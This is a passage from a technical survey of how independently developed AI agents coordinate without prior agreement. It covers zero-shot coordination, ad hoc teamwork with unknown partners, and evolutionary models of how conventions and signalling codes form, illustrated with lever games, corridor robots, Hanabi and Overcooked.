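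1. The developer plays out the plan many times, shuffling the agents' labels each time, and records what happens.
2. The developer removes the labels from each record by writing 0 for the first lever that appears and 1 for the next new one. A match followed by "repeat" becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, and a match followed by "switch" becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, whichever lever the agents started with.
3. The network turns each record into a number. The developer averages over all the records and over both ways of numbering the agents.

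In the two-stage lever game, choosing between two trained plans raised the average cross-play score from −0.03 to 0.14. The score was 0.48 with four plans and reached the maximum of 0.50 with eight. Two plans are too few because both training runs often produce the same plan, and a developer that has only "switch" plans can't pick "repeat".

Treutlein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 different random seeds for the network. Only 4 of the resulting functions favoured "repeat". With the other 16, two agents that had just found a working lever would both abandon it. The agents would still match every time, but only because their developers had agreed on the same random numbers.

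This is why Treutlein and colleagues find their own solution unsatisfying. The shared function is a convention, since any of the 20 would work as long as everyone used the same one, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid such arbitrary agreements. They conclude that the label-free problem is the wrong target for research. They suggest instead letting developers share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. "Prefer the simpler plan" seems to be an idea, but two companies would probably have to define simplicity the same way for it to settle every tie.

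The objection matters less to companies that only want their products to work together. Treutlein and colleagues accept that a central authority could recommend one tie-breaking function to everyone. That single agreement would cover many tasks, including unforeseen ones, even if the developers could not train their agents together or share labels for each task.

### When the agents have different jobs

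Treutlein and colleagues' asymmetric lever game shows that agents trained with other-play can face coordination problems beyond choosing among its best plans. The game has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the agents earn 1 if both pull the first lever or both pull the second, and lose 1 otherwise. In the last round, the first agent earns 1 for the team by pulling the third lever, whatever the second agent does.

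The extra job distinguishes the agents, so a plan can give them different roles. If they mismatch in the first round, one agent can keep its lever while the other switches, and they will match in the second round. The plan can assign either agent to switch. After a match, they can again both repeat or both switch. This gives four best plans, each scoring an average of 2, with 0 from the first round and 1 from each of the next two.

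Of the 320 training runs, 44% produced the plan in which the second agent switches after a mismatch and both repeat after a match. The other three plans came up in 21%, 19% and 16% of runs. Agents from different runs scored an average of 0.90, and the hash-based rule raised this to 1.97 when each developer chose from 32 plans. Because one plan is more common, developers could also agree to use whichever plan their training produces most often.

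Treutlein and colleagues still consider all four plans unreasonable, because having a job to do in the third round gives an agent no reason to switch, or to stay, in the second. They would prefer both agents to choose at random after a mismatch. If the agents repeat after a match, this plan scores 1.5, so other-play chooses plans that score 2 instead. But the agents score 2 only if their developers have chosen the same plan. If both plans repeat after a match but differ on which agent switches after a mismatch, the agents score 1.

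Two vehicles at a narrow passage, such as a van with a parcel to deliver on the far side and an empty taxi, may be in this position. Both developers' software may recognise the difference between the vehicles, but that difference does not determine which should go first.

### Training without a list of symmetries

Other-play also requires developers to know the task's symmetries before training. The symmetry between colours in Hanabi is easy to spot, but finding all of a task's symmetries is generally about as hard as deciding whether two large networks are identical except for their node names. Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid this requirement.

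Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, infer the symmetries from agents that have failed to coordinate. They train several pairs by self-play, then look for relabellings that turn one pair's behaviour into another's. If one pair always uses signal A where another uses signal B, swapping A and B is probably a symmetry. They train new pairs with other-play using all the relabellings found so far, and repeat until agents from different pairs do as well together as with their own partners. This method finds only symmetries that lead to incompatible plans, which are the ones that matter for coordination.

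Bullard and colleagues tested their method in a game where a robot signals one of several messages to a camera by moving to a square on a grid. Longer moves use more energy, and some messages are more common than others. The best convention uses the shortest moves for the most common messages, so two separately trained agents can arrive at it without agreeing on a code. But squares at the same distance take the same energy to reach, and self-play agents gave them different meanings in different runs. The method discovered these symmetries and did as well as other-play given a complete list of them. This result depended on the differences in energy use and message frequency. If signals used no energy and all messages were equally common, every code would be as good as any other, and knowing the symmetries wouldn't help the agents choose one.

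*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) also learns symmetries for other-play, but they are approximate and the method may miss some. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) instead builds symmetry into the agent's network. When the labels in the agent's observations change, the labels in its actions change in the same way, so it cannot favour blue over red. Developers can also apply this method to a trained agent, and in Hanabi it did better than earlier methods designed to respect symmetries.

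A much simpler approach is to make agents behave more randomly during training. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over its options, and developers commonly add a small reward for entropy so that the agent explores. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) make this reward much larger than usual in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. In ordinary self-play, a convention starts when one agent happens to choose an option slightly more often. That makes the option more valuable to its partner, which then chooses it more often too. A large enough reward for entropy stops this process. After training, the agents always take their most probable action.

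Forkel and colleagues prove that above some level of the entropy reward, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the task's symmetries. The proof applies to idealised training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps and stores a separate probability for every situation. They also claimed a proof for training with noisy, finite steps, but withdrew it after finding a mistake.

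The method nevertheless worked very well in Hanabi, where the agents were neural networks trained in the usual way. With two players and a low entropy reward, agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Making the reward five times larger raised the cross-play average to 24.45 and barely changed self-play, at 24.48. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Agents trained with somewhat different entropy rewards also played together almost perfectly as long as both rewards were high, so developers would not need to agree on an exact value.

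Training agents with partners that act almost at random can also lead them away from a good plan. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and the team gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Alice can switch a light on or off to signal the answer, give up some points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. Without a convention for what the light means, she should show him the animal. The method finds this plan when showing takes 3 points. When it takes 8, the team would still end up with 2 points if Bob guessed correctly, but Alice learns to quit because Bob guesses so randomly during training that showing him the animal earns less than quitting. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents from different runs became compatible only when the entropy reward was so high that they could no longer learn to play effectively.

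The ten-lever game has the same problem. If a partner pulls each lever about one time in ten, a lever that pays 1 earns about 0.1 on average, and the lever that pays 0.9 earns about 0.09. Agents trained with a very high entropy reward will therefore choose among the nine tied levers and match one time in nine. Agents trained with other-play choose the 0.9 lever because the training shuffles the partner's labels without making the partner's choices more random.

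### Taking hints at face value

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) addresses conventions that shuffling the colours does not remove, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card". In self-play, agents learn to read extra meaning into a hint because their partners learn to give hints with that meaning. Off-belief learning prevents this by having an agent interpret all past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, while assuming that future moves will follow the policy it is learning. If the reference policy ignores the cards, the receiver of a blue hint infers only which cards are blue, so a hidden meaning cannot develop.

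If the method starts from any reference policy that ignores what it observes, it should in theory produce the best policy that uses only such literal information. Developers can then use the result as a new reference policy and repeat the procedure, letting agents draw further conclusions from each other's moves one level at a time. In Hanabi, the final agents scored about as well in self-play as other-play agents and significantly better in cross-play. Even after the first level, they coordinated better than agents from any earlier method with a bot that imitates human players. Forkel and colleagues' implementation of the method averaged 24.30 in two-player cross-play, just below the 24.45 they reached with high entropy. The high-entropy runs took a little over 40 hours of computing each, compared with more than 240 for the other method.

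Such scores are close to the maximum of 25, but they are weak evidence of how well agents handle pure ties. A literal hint in Hanabi already gives the partner useful information, so agents can play very well without settling on an arbitrary code.

### A cue from the partner

When all the options are alike, agents need new information to choose between them. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried giving each agent a view of what its partner was looking at. The idea came from the way people use each other's gaze to settle on an object.

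They tested this in a matching task with five cards. Both agents see the same cards, but the colours and positions are shuffled separately for each agent, so neither can use "the red one" or "the one on the left". They have seven steps to look around and point at cards before each privately chooses one. The agents' network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map, translated into its own arrangement of the cards. An additional training signal rewards each agent for attending to the cards its partner will look at next.

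Agents that could follow each other's attention chose the same card 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% of the time with partners from other runs. They gradually moved their attention to the same card and then chose it. Other-play agents that couldn't follow their partner's attention matched one time in five, the usual rate without labels, and so did high-entropy agents from different runs.

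Agents needed more than a view of their partner's attention to coordinate. When Benintendi and colleagues left out the other-play shuffling, agents always matched their training partners but matched others only by chance, because they went back to conventions about colour or position. Performance also fell to chance without the training signal that directs attention to the cards. The agents could still improve, since they had seven steps, and by Haller and Crawford's reasoning two players who see each other's choices need at most three rounds to match on one of five options.

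The method also helped in more complex tasks. In a version of Overcooked where only one agent knows the recipe, average cross-play scores were 132 with shared attention and 117 with other-play alone, even though the agents' fields of view overlapped for only about two-thirds of the game. But the agents in these experiments had the same network design and training method, and differed only in their random seeds. Robots from two companies would first need a way to show each other what they are attending to, and a common way to describe its location. They could probably use a more visible signal than an attention map, such as a turning camera or a small movement towards one option.

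### What developers would have to share

Most tests of other-play pair agents from different runs of one program, whereas real developers would each write their own. To test whether this matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, created 22 implementations of other-play for Yokai, varying details such as the network design, learning-rate schedule and weight initialization. They trained eight pairs of agents with each and kept the 11 implementations that played well enough in self-play. Agents from different runs of one implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

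This is encouraging for developers who agree on other-play but write their own code. However, one team produced the result by testing variations of one learning algorithm in one game. Two companies might disagree about something more basic, such as which symmetries the task has. How an agent represents what it sees can also matter. In the Overcooked task, an earlier team's other-play agents averaged only 47 in cross-play. Benintendi and colleagues reached 117, mainly by centring each agent's view on that agent instead of using a fixed map of the kitchen. With the fixed map, the agents had developed conventions about particular places, and shuffling the ingredients did not remove them.

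Developers who share a learning principle can therefore train their agents to avoid ties when there is a good alternative, such as slowing down in the corridor. For language models, Hayler and colleagues suggest that the principle could be written instructions that all developers include. But two robots that can only swerve left or right will still crash half the time if their developers have agreed only on other-play. They also need a common rule or a chance to see what the other is about to do.

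## Can an agent learn a stranger's convention while working with it?

Two robots that meet in a corridor every day can stop colliding without a common rule if one of them learns which side the other takes. The other robot's developer doesn't have to do anything. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it cannot choose or change, a problem they called ad hoc teamwork. Their opening example is a group of strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist. The strangers have no common language and don't know who has a phone or who has learned first aid.

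In zero-shot coordination, all the developers build their agents to work with strangers, and they may agree on a training method beforehand. An ad hoc agent can't count on either. Its teammate may be an old program that nobody can change, and may not even represent other agents as teammates, so the ad hoc agent has to do all the adapting.

Stone and colleagues propose testing such an agent by substituting it into existing teams. The tester draws a team that can do the task from a pool of competent agents, replaces a random member with the new agent and records the team's score. When two agents are tested this way across many teams and tasks, the one with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, but only for that pool and those tasks. An agent that works well with one company's warehouse robots may do badly with another's.

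### Working out the teammate's type

The classic method treats the stranger as one of several known types and infers which one from its behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent meets anyone, its developer assembles a set of teammate types, either by writing them or by recording past teammates. Each type comes with a model that predicts its moves and with a best response, which is the policy that earns the most with that type.
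2. The agent gives each type a starting probability.
3. When the teammate moves, the agent checks how likely each type was to make that move. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a type is proportional to its old probability times the probability that this type would have made the move.
4. The agent plays the best response to the most probable type, or plans against all the types in proportion to their probabilities.
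5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 after every move.

Suppose a corridor robot has two types in its set, "keeps right" and "keeps left", and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Obstacles sometimes get in the way, so it expects either type to keep to its usual side only 95% of the time. It then sees the stranger pass another robot on the right. The probability that the stranger is the type that keeps right becomes

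(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

If the robot now keeps right too, its chance of passing the stranger safely rises from 50% to about 90%. If the stranger passes on the right again, the probability that it follows a keep-right convention would rise to 0.997.

One observation reveals so much because the set contains only two types. If the robot adds a third type that tosses a coin at every meeting, and starts with a probability of one-third for each, one pass on the right leaves "keeps right" at 63% and the coin tosser at 33%. Five passes in a row on the right bring "keeps right" to 96%. A robot also can't recognise a convention that is missing from its set. If the stranger always keeps to the north wall, it passes on its right when heading west and on its left when heading east. After one meeting in each direction, the observations cancel out and the robot is back at 50% for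 each side, even though the stranger is perfectly predictable.

Plain Bayesian updating can also permanently rule out a type that was nearly right, if the type's model gives zero probability to a move that the teammate then makes. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) therefore uses a more gradual rule. The rule multiplies each type's probability by 1 − 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the type would have made the observed move, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the corridor with two types, one pass on the right would raise "keeps right" only to about 52%, and it would take more than 30 such passes to reach 95%. But the agent acts on the most probable type, so it would still keep right after the first observation.

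### Soccer teams and student programs

Barrett and Stone tested this method in simulated robot soccer, using teammates that other people had written. The teammates came from six of the top eight teams in a 2013 RoboCup competition, plus a basic program that many teams build on. Their agent played 100,000 short attacks with each of these seven teams and learned a separate policy for each. It then joined one of the seven at random, without being told which.

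With two attackers against two defenders, the agent soon scored about as often as one that knew its teammate's identity. From the start, it did better than an agent that used a single policy for all seven teams and scored in about 38% of attacks. With one attacker, the teams scored in 19%. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues also report in *Making Friends on the Fly* that after five attacks the agent rated the correct type most probable 90% of the time, although it took more than 15 attacks to give that type a probability above 90%.

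They also tried choosing among the seven policies by how often each led to a goal. This method needed about 1,750 attacks to do as well as the single policy. An attack's outcome depends partly on luck and gives the agent only one piece of information, whereas the teammate's movements give it information at every step. An agent learning a convention should therefore track its partner's actions as well as whether the pair succeeds.

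In the soccer test, the correct type was always in the agent's set. Barrett and colleagues removed this advantage in a pursuit game, in which four predators on a grid must surround a prey, one on each side. The game is partly a diverging task, because the predators have to take different sides. The teammates were 29 programs that students had written for a course, without considering how they would work with strangers. The agent's set contained only four types, none taken from the students' programs. One type heads for the nearest free side of the prey. Another gives the closest side to the predator that is farthest away.

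The predators caught the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 steps with the agent on the team, compared with 9.97 when the fourth predator ran the students' own program. So an approximate type can be good enough when it roughly predicts where a teammate will go. It would be less useful in a pure tie such as the corridor, where a model doesn't help if it is wrong about which side the other agent will take, even if it gets everything else right.

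### The ad hoc Hanabi challenge

Hanabi is a harder test because a partner's convention determines what its hints mean. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a standard set of partners by training programs to imitate people. The training data were 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online community whose members share a collection of hint conventions. They then improved the imitators through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. Entrants may study 3,079 of the human games, but can play with the imitators only through a server, which limits them to 1,000 games.

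A team that makes three mistakes gets 0. Average scores out of 25 in the two-player game included:

| Agent | Human games studied | Score with the imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a simpler imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | None | 14.01 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its prompt | None | 9.91 |
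| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 |

The population in the third row came from 36 training runs, with four versions of the agent saved from each. The agent that practised with these 144 partners did better than one trained by plain self-play, but the partners did not use the conventions that people use.

Off-belief learning, which starts from the literal meaning of hints, did best without any human data, and it beat an agent trained on 1,858 human games. But when Dizdarević and colleagues trained the second agent's method on their entire dataset, it averaged 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the imitators scored with each other. Learning the partner's convention added about a point and a half, but this gain required far more data than a newcomer could collect by playing with a stranger.

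DeepSeek-R1's low scores are weak evidence about current language models. The model dates from early 2025 and played only 100 games in each condition. In the three-player game, it scored 14.62 with the conventions in its prompt, higher than any other entrant, although off-belief learning was not included.

Agents in this challenge do most of their learning before the game. The imitators' networks stay fixed during play, but the imitators still respond to events in the current game, including signs that a partner is using other conventions. An agent that learned only while playing would have to work out the meaning of each hint from a few dozen moves.

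Expert human players find this difficult too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an experiment with unfamiliar partners in which two AI agents outscored experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. When experts played with other experts, they clearly outscored the AI agents, though the groups were small.

### Learning during the encounter

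Some recent systems try to learn about a partner as they play. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained sequence models on records of play in a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. At test time, the models' weights stayed fixed, so they could adapt only by using the record of play so far. This approach had worked well for single agents, but with unseen partners the models often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement over many episodes. The partners in the training data had been trained by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules, so the models faced quite unfamiliar behaviour.

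General language models have done better, at least in the original Overcooked. *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, by Jing, Li and colleagues, uses one language model to predict the partner's next move from examples of its earlier moves, and another to predict what will happen in the kitchen. The agent simulates many possible continuations and picks the action with the best average result. With models of fewer than 10 billion parameters and no training on the game, it generally outperformed earlier methods with unseen partners, and more computing time improved its play. *ReCollab* (2025) is closer to the classic method. A language model classifies the teammate's type from a description of its behaviour, and the agent plays the best response to that type.

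An agent can do well with a stranger without adapting to it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that combined xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini scored between the averages each model got with its own copies, 14.9 for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. The mixed teams did not collapse the way teams of separately trained self-play agents do. But the models could have learned similar ways of hinting from human text, which would have left them less to learn about each other.

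It also isn't clear how much agents gain from modelling their partners. *JaxAHT* (2026) gave a range of methods equal computing budgets and tested them in Overcooked, Hanabi and a food-gathering game. No method was consistently best, and modelling the partner helped mainly in tasks with distinct roles. This may be because a partner that sticks to one role quickly shows which role is left. For example, if one cook only chops onions, the other can tell that it should work the stove.

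### Strangers that meet only once

An agent that takes its partner as given can do worse than two developers could have done together, even if it responds to that partner as well as possible. In a single round of the ten-lever game, the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pull any of the nine tied levers, which earns about 0.11. Treutlein and colleagues point out that agents built for zero-shot coordination would both pull the 0.9 lever instead.

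This comparison changes over many rounds. If the partner always pulls the same lever and the agent can see which, the agent can copy it from the second round onwards and earn 1 each time. After nine rounds, it will have earned 8.11 on average, slightly more than the 8.10 that two agents would earn by always pulling the 0.9 lever. In a shorter encounter, the agents would do better with the 0.9 lever.

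Nine rounds of learning don't help agents that must succeed in the first. If two cars swerve to incompatible sides at speed, they crash before they can learn each other's conventions. In one of the Hanabi games that Hayler and colleagues recorded, the team had a single life, and GPT 5.2 lost it by interpreting a hint from Gemini 3 Pro according to a convention that Gemini wasn't following.

An agent can sometimes avoid this problem by watching the stranger before it has to act. Barrett and colleagues let their agent observe a new team of predators for 100 steps before joining it. The agent did better when it combined these observations with extensive records of 28 other teams than when it used the records alone. A corridor robot could likewise watch the stranger pass others first, though this would help only if the stranger uses the same convention with everyone.

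### Two agents that both adapt

The tests by Barrett and colleagues, and the sequence-model benchmark, used partners that did not learn. This lets researchers measure how well one agent adapts, but it leaves out the case where two companies both follow the advice in this literature. Stone and colleagues noted in 2010 that an agent should simply learn a fixed teammate's strategy and play the best response, but that the problem becomes complicated if the teammate also adapts. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) still lists teammates that learn as an open problem.

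Suppose two robots meet repeatedly in a corridor, and each plans to take whichever side the other took last time. At the first meeting, robot A keeps right, robot B keeps left, and they collide. At the second, A goes left to match B, B goes right to match A, and they collide again. At the third, they switch back and collide once more. Each robot responds correctly to what the other did last time, but the other has switched sides for the same reason.

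More careful learners can have the same problem. Suppose both robots use Bayes' rule with two types, "keeps right" and "keeps left", and each tosses a coin when the types are equally probable. If they mismatch at the first meeting, each becomes 95% sure of the other's type and switches sides, so they are certain to mismatch at the second. Each has then seen the other go once to each side, so the probabilities return to 50% and both toss coins again. They need three meetings on average to get their first match, whereas two robots that ignored the evidence and tossed coins every time would need only two. If the robots replaced the coin with fixed preferences, A for right and B for left, they would never match.

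The usual remedy is for one agent to keep its behaviour fixed. If A always keeps right and B adapts, they pass safely from the second meeting onwards. Stone and colleagues describe a related case in which an agent that knows which levers give the most reward works with a learner that always chooses the lever with the highest average so far. The knowledgeable agent may give up some reward to show the learner a better lever, and can plan this exactly because it knows the learner's rule. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues develop this idea of teaching or leading a partner in *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*.

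But deciding which robot leads and which follows is also a diverging task with two equally good solutions. If both robots adapt, each keeps switching sides in response to the other, and if both keep to incompatible sides, they collide every time. Adding "adapts to me" to each robot's set of types doesn't solve this, because a robot that identifies its partner as a follower should keep to its side, and if both reach that conclusion, neither will switch. Barrett and colleagues note that the problem can become recursive when agents model each other in this way.

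Sometimes the situation determines which agent leads and which follows. An old robot that can no longer receive updates will keep its convention, so a new robot that recognises the model can safely follow that convention. Otherwise the agents can choose at random until they happen to coordinate, as in a 1999 algorithm by Craig Boutilier that Treutlein and colleagues cite. This needs no leader, but both developers have to make their agents stop adapting during this process.

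Learning a partner's convention can therefore replace agreeing on one when the agents work together for a long time, errors do little harm and the partner stays consistent. Slow warehouse robots from two manufacturers could meet these conditions if they pass each other hundreds of times a day and only one manufacturer's robots adapt. Cars from different companies that meet once at a narrow passage do not satisfy them. Even in the warehouse, a software update could change the side that one robot takes. If the other robot had seen it keep right a hundred times and used plain Bayesian updating with two fixed types, it would need to see a hundred passes on the left before considering both sides equally likely again.

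## How do conventions form when nobody sets them?

Two agents that adapt to each other can keep swapping sides without ever matching. A large population is less likely to get stuck like this, because its members keep changing partners, and a rule that is slightly more common by chance also works slightly more often. The philosopher David Hume thought conventions could arise from repeated dealings without any agreement. Evolutionary models describe when this happens, and researchers have recently begun testing them on populations of language models.

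### A game with two codes

In his 1969 book, Lewis used a small game to explain how signals could get a meaning without a prior agreement in words. Suppose a building has two lifts, only one of which works on any given day, and each is equally likely to be the working one. One robot, the sender, can see which lift works and flashes a lamp blue or white. Another robot, the receiver, can see only the lamp and has to choose a lift. Both robots earn 1 if the receiver takes the working lift and 0 otherwise. This Lewis signalling game has two states (which lift works), two signals and two acts, with one right act for each state.

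Two codes work every time: blue for lift 1 and white for lift 2, or the reverse. Either becomes a signalling convention when both robots use it, that is, a shared mapping from what the sender sees to the signal it sends, and from the signal to the receiver's act. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) gives the success rates for the other combinations. If the sender always flashes the same colour, or the receiver always takes the same lift, they succeed half the time. If the sender uses one code and the receiver uses the other, they fail every time, which is worse than if they ignored the lamp.

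Lewis thought people would pick a code that stands out. His example was a scarecrow planted chest-deep in quicksand to warn other travellers. Huttegger objects that the scarecrow warns only travellers who already take it to represent a person in danger. Blue and white don't offer even this kind of hint. But a population of robots could still reach a code if its members did more of whatever had worked.

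### Copying what works

Suppose that robots meet at random and that rules which earn more gain followers. The replicator equation describes how the share of each rule changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that follows rule i, uᵢ is what those agents earn on average, and ū is the average for the whole population. A rule spreads if its followers earn more than average and declines if they earn less. Biologists introduced the equation in 1978 to model natural selection, but it also describes agents that imitate successful neighbours. A similar process would occur if a company kept the versions of its agent that performed best in use and retired the rest.

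Suppose that a share x of the robots use blue for lift 1, both as senders and as receivers, and the rest use white for lift 1. A blue-for-1 robot succeeds whenever it meets another of its kind, so it earns x on average, while a white-for-1 robot earns 1 − x. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

which is positive when x is above one-half and negative when it is below. From 51% the share climbs towards 100%, and from 49% it falls towards zero. Only an exact half-and-half split stays as it is, and the smallest disturbance would tip it.

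Huttegger's full model has 16 types of agent, each combining one of four ways of sending with one of four ways of reading. Each agent is equally likely to be sender or receiver. Agents of some types would misunderstand their own copies. Even so, Huttegger proved that when the two states are equally likely, a starting population chosen at random reaches one of the two codes with probability 1. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, recalls claiming in 1996, based on such simple cases, that the emergence of meaning was a "moral certainty", and then asks how far the result generalises.

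### Codes that stay incomplete

This result does not extend to two states with unequal probabilities. Suppose lift 1 works 90% of the time and lift 2 works the other 10%. A receiver that ignores the lamp and always takes lift 1 succeeds 90% of the time, so it has little to gain from watching the lamp. Suppose also that most senders always flash blue, while a few use blue for lift 1 and white for lift 2, and a few do the reverse. A receiver that starts taking lift 2 when it sees white gains 10 percentage points with the first few but loses 90 with the second. It does better overall only if the first group outnumbers the second by more than nine to one. Senders have no reason to move towards either code, because receivers ignore the lamps.

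Huttegger proved that a significant share of starting populations end up without a full code whenever the two states differ in probability. In his simulations, almost half did when one state was nearly certain.

With three or more states, populations can get stuck with a flawed code even if all the states are equally likely. Suppose there are three lifts and three colours, and every sender flashes blue for lifts 1 and 3, while some flash white for lift 2 and others flash green. Receivers take lift 1 on blue and lift 2 on white or green, so they succeed two-thirds of the time. A better code would use green for lift 3, but no robot gains by starting to use it alone. A sender that flashes green for lift 3 sends receivers to lift 2, and a receiver that reads green as lift 3 fails with the senders that still use green for lift 2.

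Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, describes exactly which incomplete codes can persist. Two states can share a signal, or two signals can stand for one state. But a signal cannot remain unused while receivers never guess one of the states, because an agent can then start using the spare signal without lowering its payoff. This offers a way out of the three-lift trap. White and green work equally well for lift 2, so how often each is used can drift at random, and if green falls out of use, it becomes available for lift 3. Huttegger shows that random drift can undermine all the incomplete codes in this way, but not the full codes. He gives no estimate of how long this would take.

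### Learning from rewards

Agents can also develop a code without copying anyone, by repeating choices that earned a reward. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed a very simple form of such learning in *Learning to signal* (2009). In the lift example, it works as follows:

1. The sender has one urn for each lift, and each urn contains one blue ball and one white ball. The receiver has one urn for each colour, and each contains one ball marked "lift 1" and one marked "lift 2".
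2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the working lift and flashes that colour.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for the colour it sees and takes that lift.
4. Both put their balls back. If they succeeded, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used. If they failed, nothing changes.

The probability that the sender uses signal j for state i is therefore

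V(i, j) / (the sum of V(i, l) over all signals l),

where V(i, j) is the number of balls for signal j in the urn for state i. If the robots succeed the first time the sender flashes blue for lift 2, the chance that it flashes blue for lift 2 next time rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Unlike Haller and Crawford's players, these learners don't reason about each other or even know that they are playing a game. Still, Argiento and colleagues proved that with two equally likely states, the learners' success rate approaches 100% with probability 1. Each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. If two companies each trained a pair of robots this way, there would be a 50% chance that the two pairs learned opposite codes.

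*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extended the analysis to any number of states and signals. The expected reward still rises on average, but learning can end with an incomplete code like the one for three lifts. In one example, the agents end up succeeding 80% as often as they would with a perfect code.

Argiento and colleagues also mention a faster method for agents with fixed roles, in which the sender chooses a code and keeps it while the receiver adapts. Two developers would still have to agree that the receiver is the one to adapt.

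### How long a convention lasts

Under both the replicator equation and the urns, a population settles on a code and stays there. Real agents make occasional mistakes, and enough mistakes at once can start a new convention. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models this as adaptive play. Players drawn at random from a large population each look at a sample of what others did recently and choose the best reply to it, but occasionally one makes a mistake. As mistakes become very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time under one convention, and Young showed how to calculate which one.

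For example, suppose that robots passing in a corridor earn 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left because the floor is rougher there, and nothing if they collide. Each robot looks at five recent choices. When everyone keeps left, two mistakes in a sample are enough to make keeping right the better reply, because 2/5 × 2 is more than 3/5 × 1. When everyone keeps right, it takes four mistakes to make keeping left better. If robots err once in a hundred times, four mistakes close together are thousands of times rarer than two, so over the long run the population nearly always keeps right. (The convention that lasts is not always the one that pays most. In games with two options, it is the one an agent would choose if it thought its partner equally likely to do either, and this can favour a safe plan over a better one.)

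In a true tie, both sides of the corridor are equally good, and it takes three mistakes in a sample of five to leave either convention, so neither lasts longer than the other. Young's model then predicts long periods under each convention, with rare and sudden switches between them. Two groups can also follow different conventions at the same time. Cosma Shalizi notes in a review of Young's later book that who meets whom affects how quickly conventions change, and how likely different ones are to hold in different but connected places.

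### Roles based on visible differences

In a diverging task, copying success does not spread a single action through the population. Suppose that a share x of the agents at the narrow tunnel always enter and the rest always wait. An agent that enters succeeds when its partner waits, so it earns 1 − x, while an agent that waits earns x. The replicator equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

the same formula as for the two codes but with the opposite sign. The population moves towards an even mixture of agents that enter and agents that wait, and its pairs succeed half the time, no more often than if they tossed coins.

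When agents differ visibly, they can base a rule on that difference. If one vehicle is always larger than the other, for example, the rule can be "the larger goes first" or "the smaller goes first". Either rule succeeds whenever both agents follow it, so the more common rule succeeds more often and replaces the other, just as the more common code does. The population then has a role convention, in which agents act differently because they all apply the same rule to a difference they can all see.

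The biologist John Maynard Smith used this idea to explain why animals often settle disputes over territory without a fight. In his model, an injury harms an animal more than winning the territory benefits it. Suppose all the others follow the rule "fight if you own the territory, retreat if you are the intruder". An animal that also fights as an intruder risks injury, and one that retreats as an owner gives up territory it could have kept, so neither kind can spread. The reverse rule, in which the owner leaves, is just as stable in the simplest version of the model. Maynard Smith gave the Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* as a possible case. When one of these spiders is driven out of its hiding place and runs into a neighbour's, the neighbour moves on.

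The philosopher Cailin O'Connor applied the same reasoning to people in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). Groups that must divide up tasks do better if their members can sort themselves into types, such as men and women, and attach a role to each. The types need not be related to the task. If one role is better than the other, the convention favours the same type every time.

Suppose that going first through the tunnel is worth 2, yielding is worth 1, and getting stuck is worth nothing. If agents have no visible differences, the population settles with two-thirds of them entering, and the average reward is only 2/3. Now suppose that agents can see who made each vehicle and adopt the rule "company A's vehicles go first". When vehicles from A and B meet, A's earn 2 and B's earn 1, which is still more than the 2/3 they would average without a convention. A vehicle from B that refused to yield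 would block the tunnel and earn 0, so B has no reason to break the rule alone.

The rule also doesn't decide who goes first when two of A's vehicles meet. A difference that changes from one meeting to the next, such as which vehicle is travelling uphill, could settle meetings within a company as well as between companies, and give every company a turn at going first.

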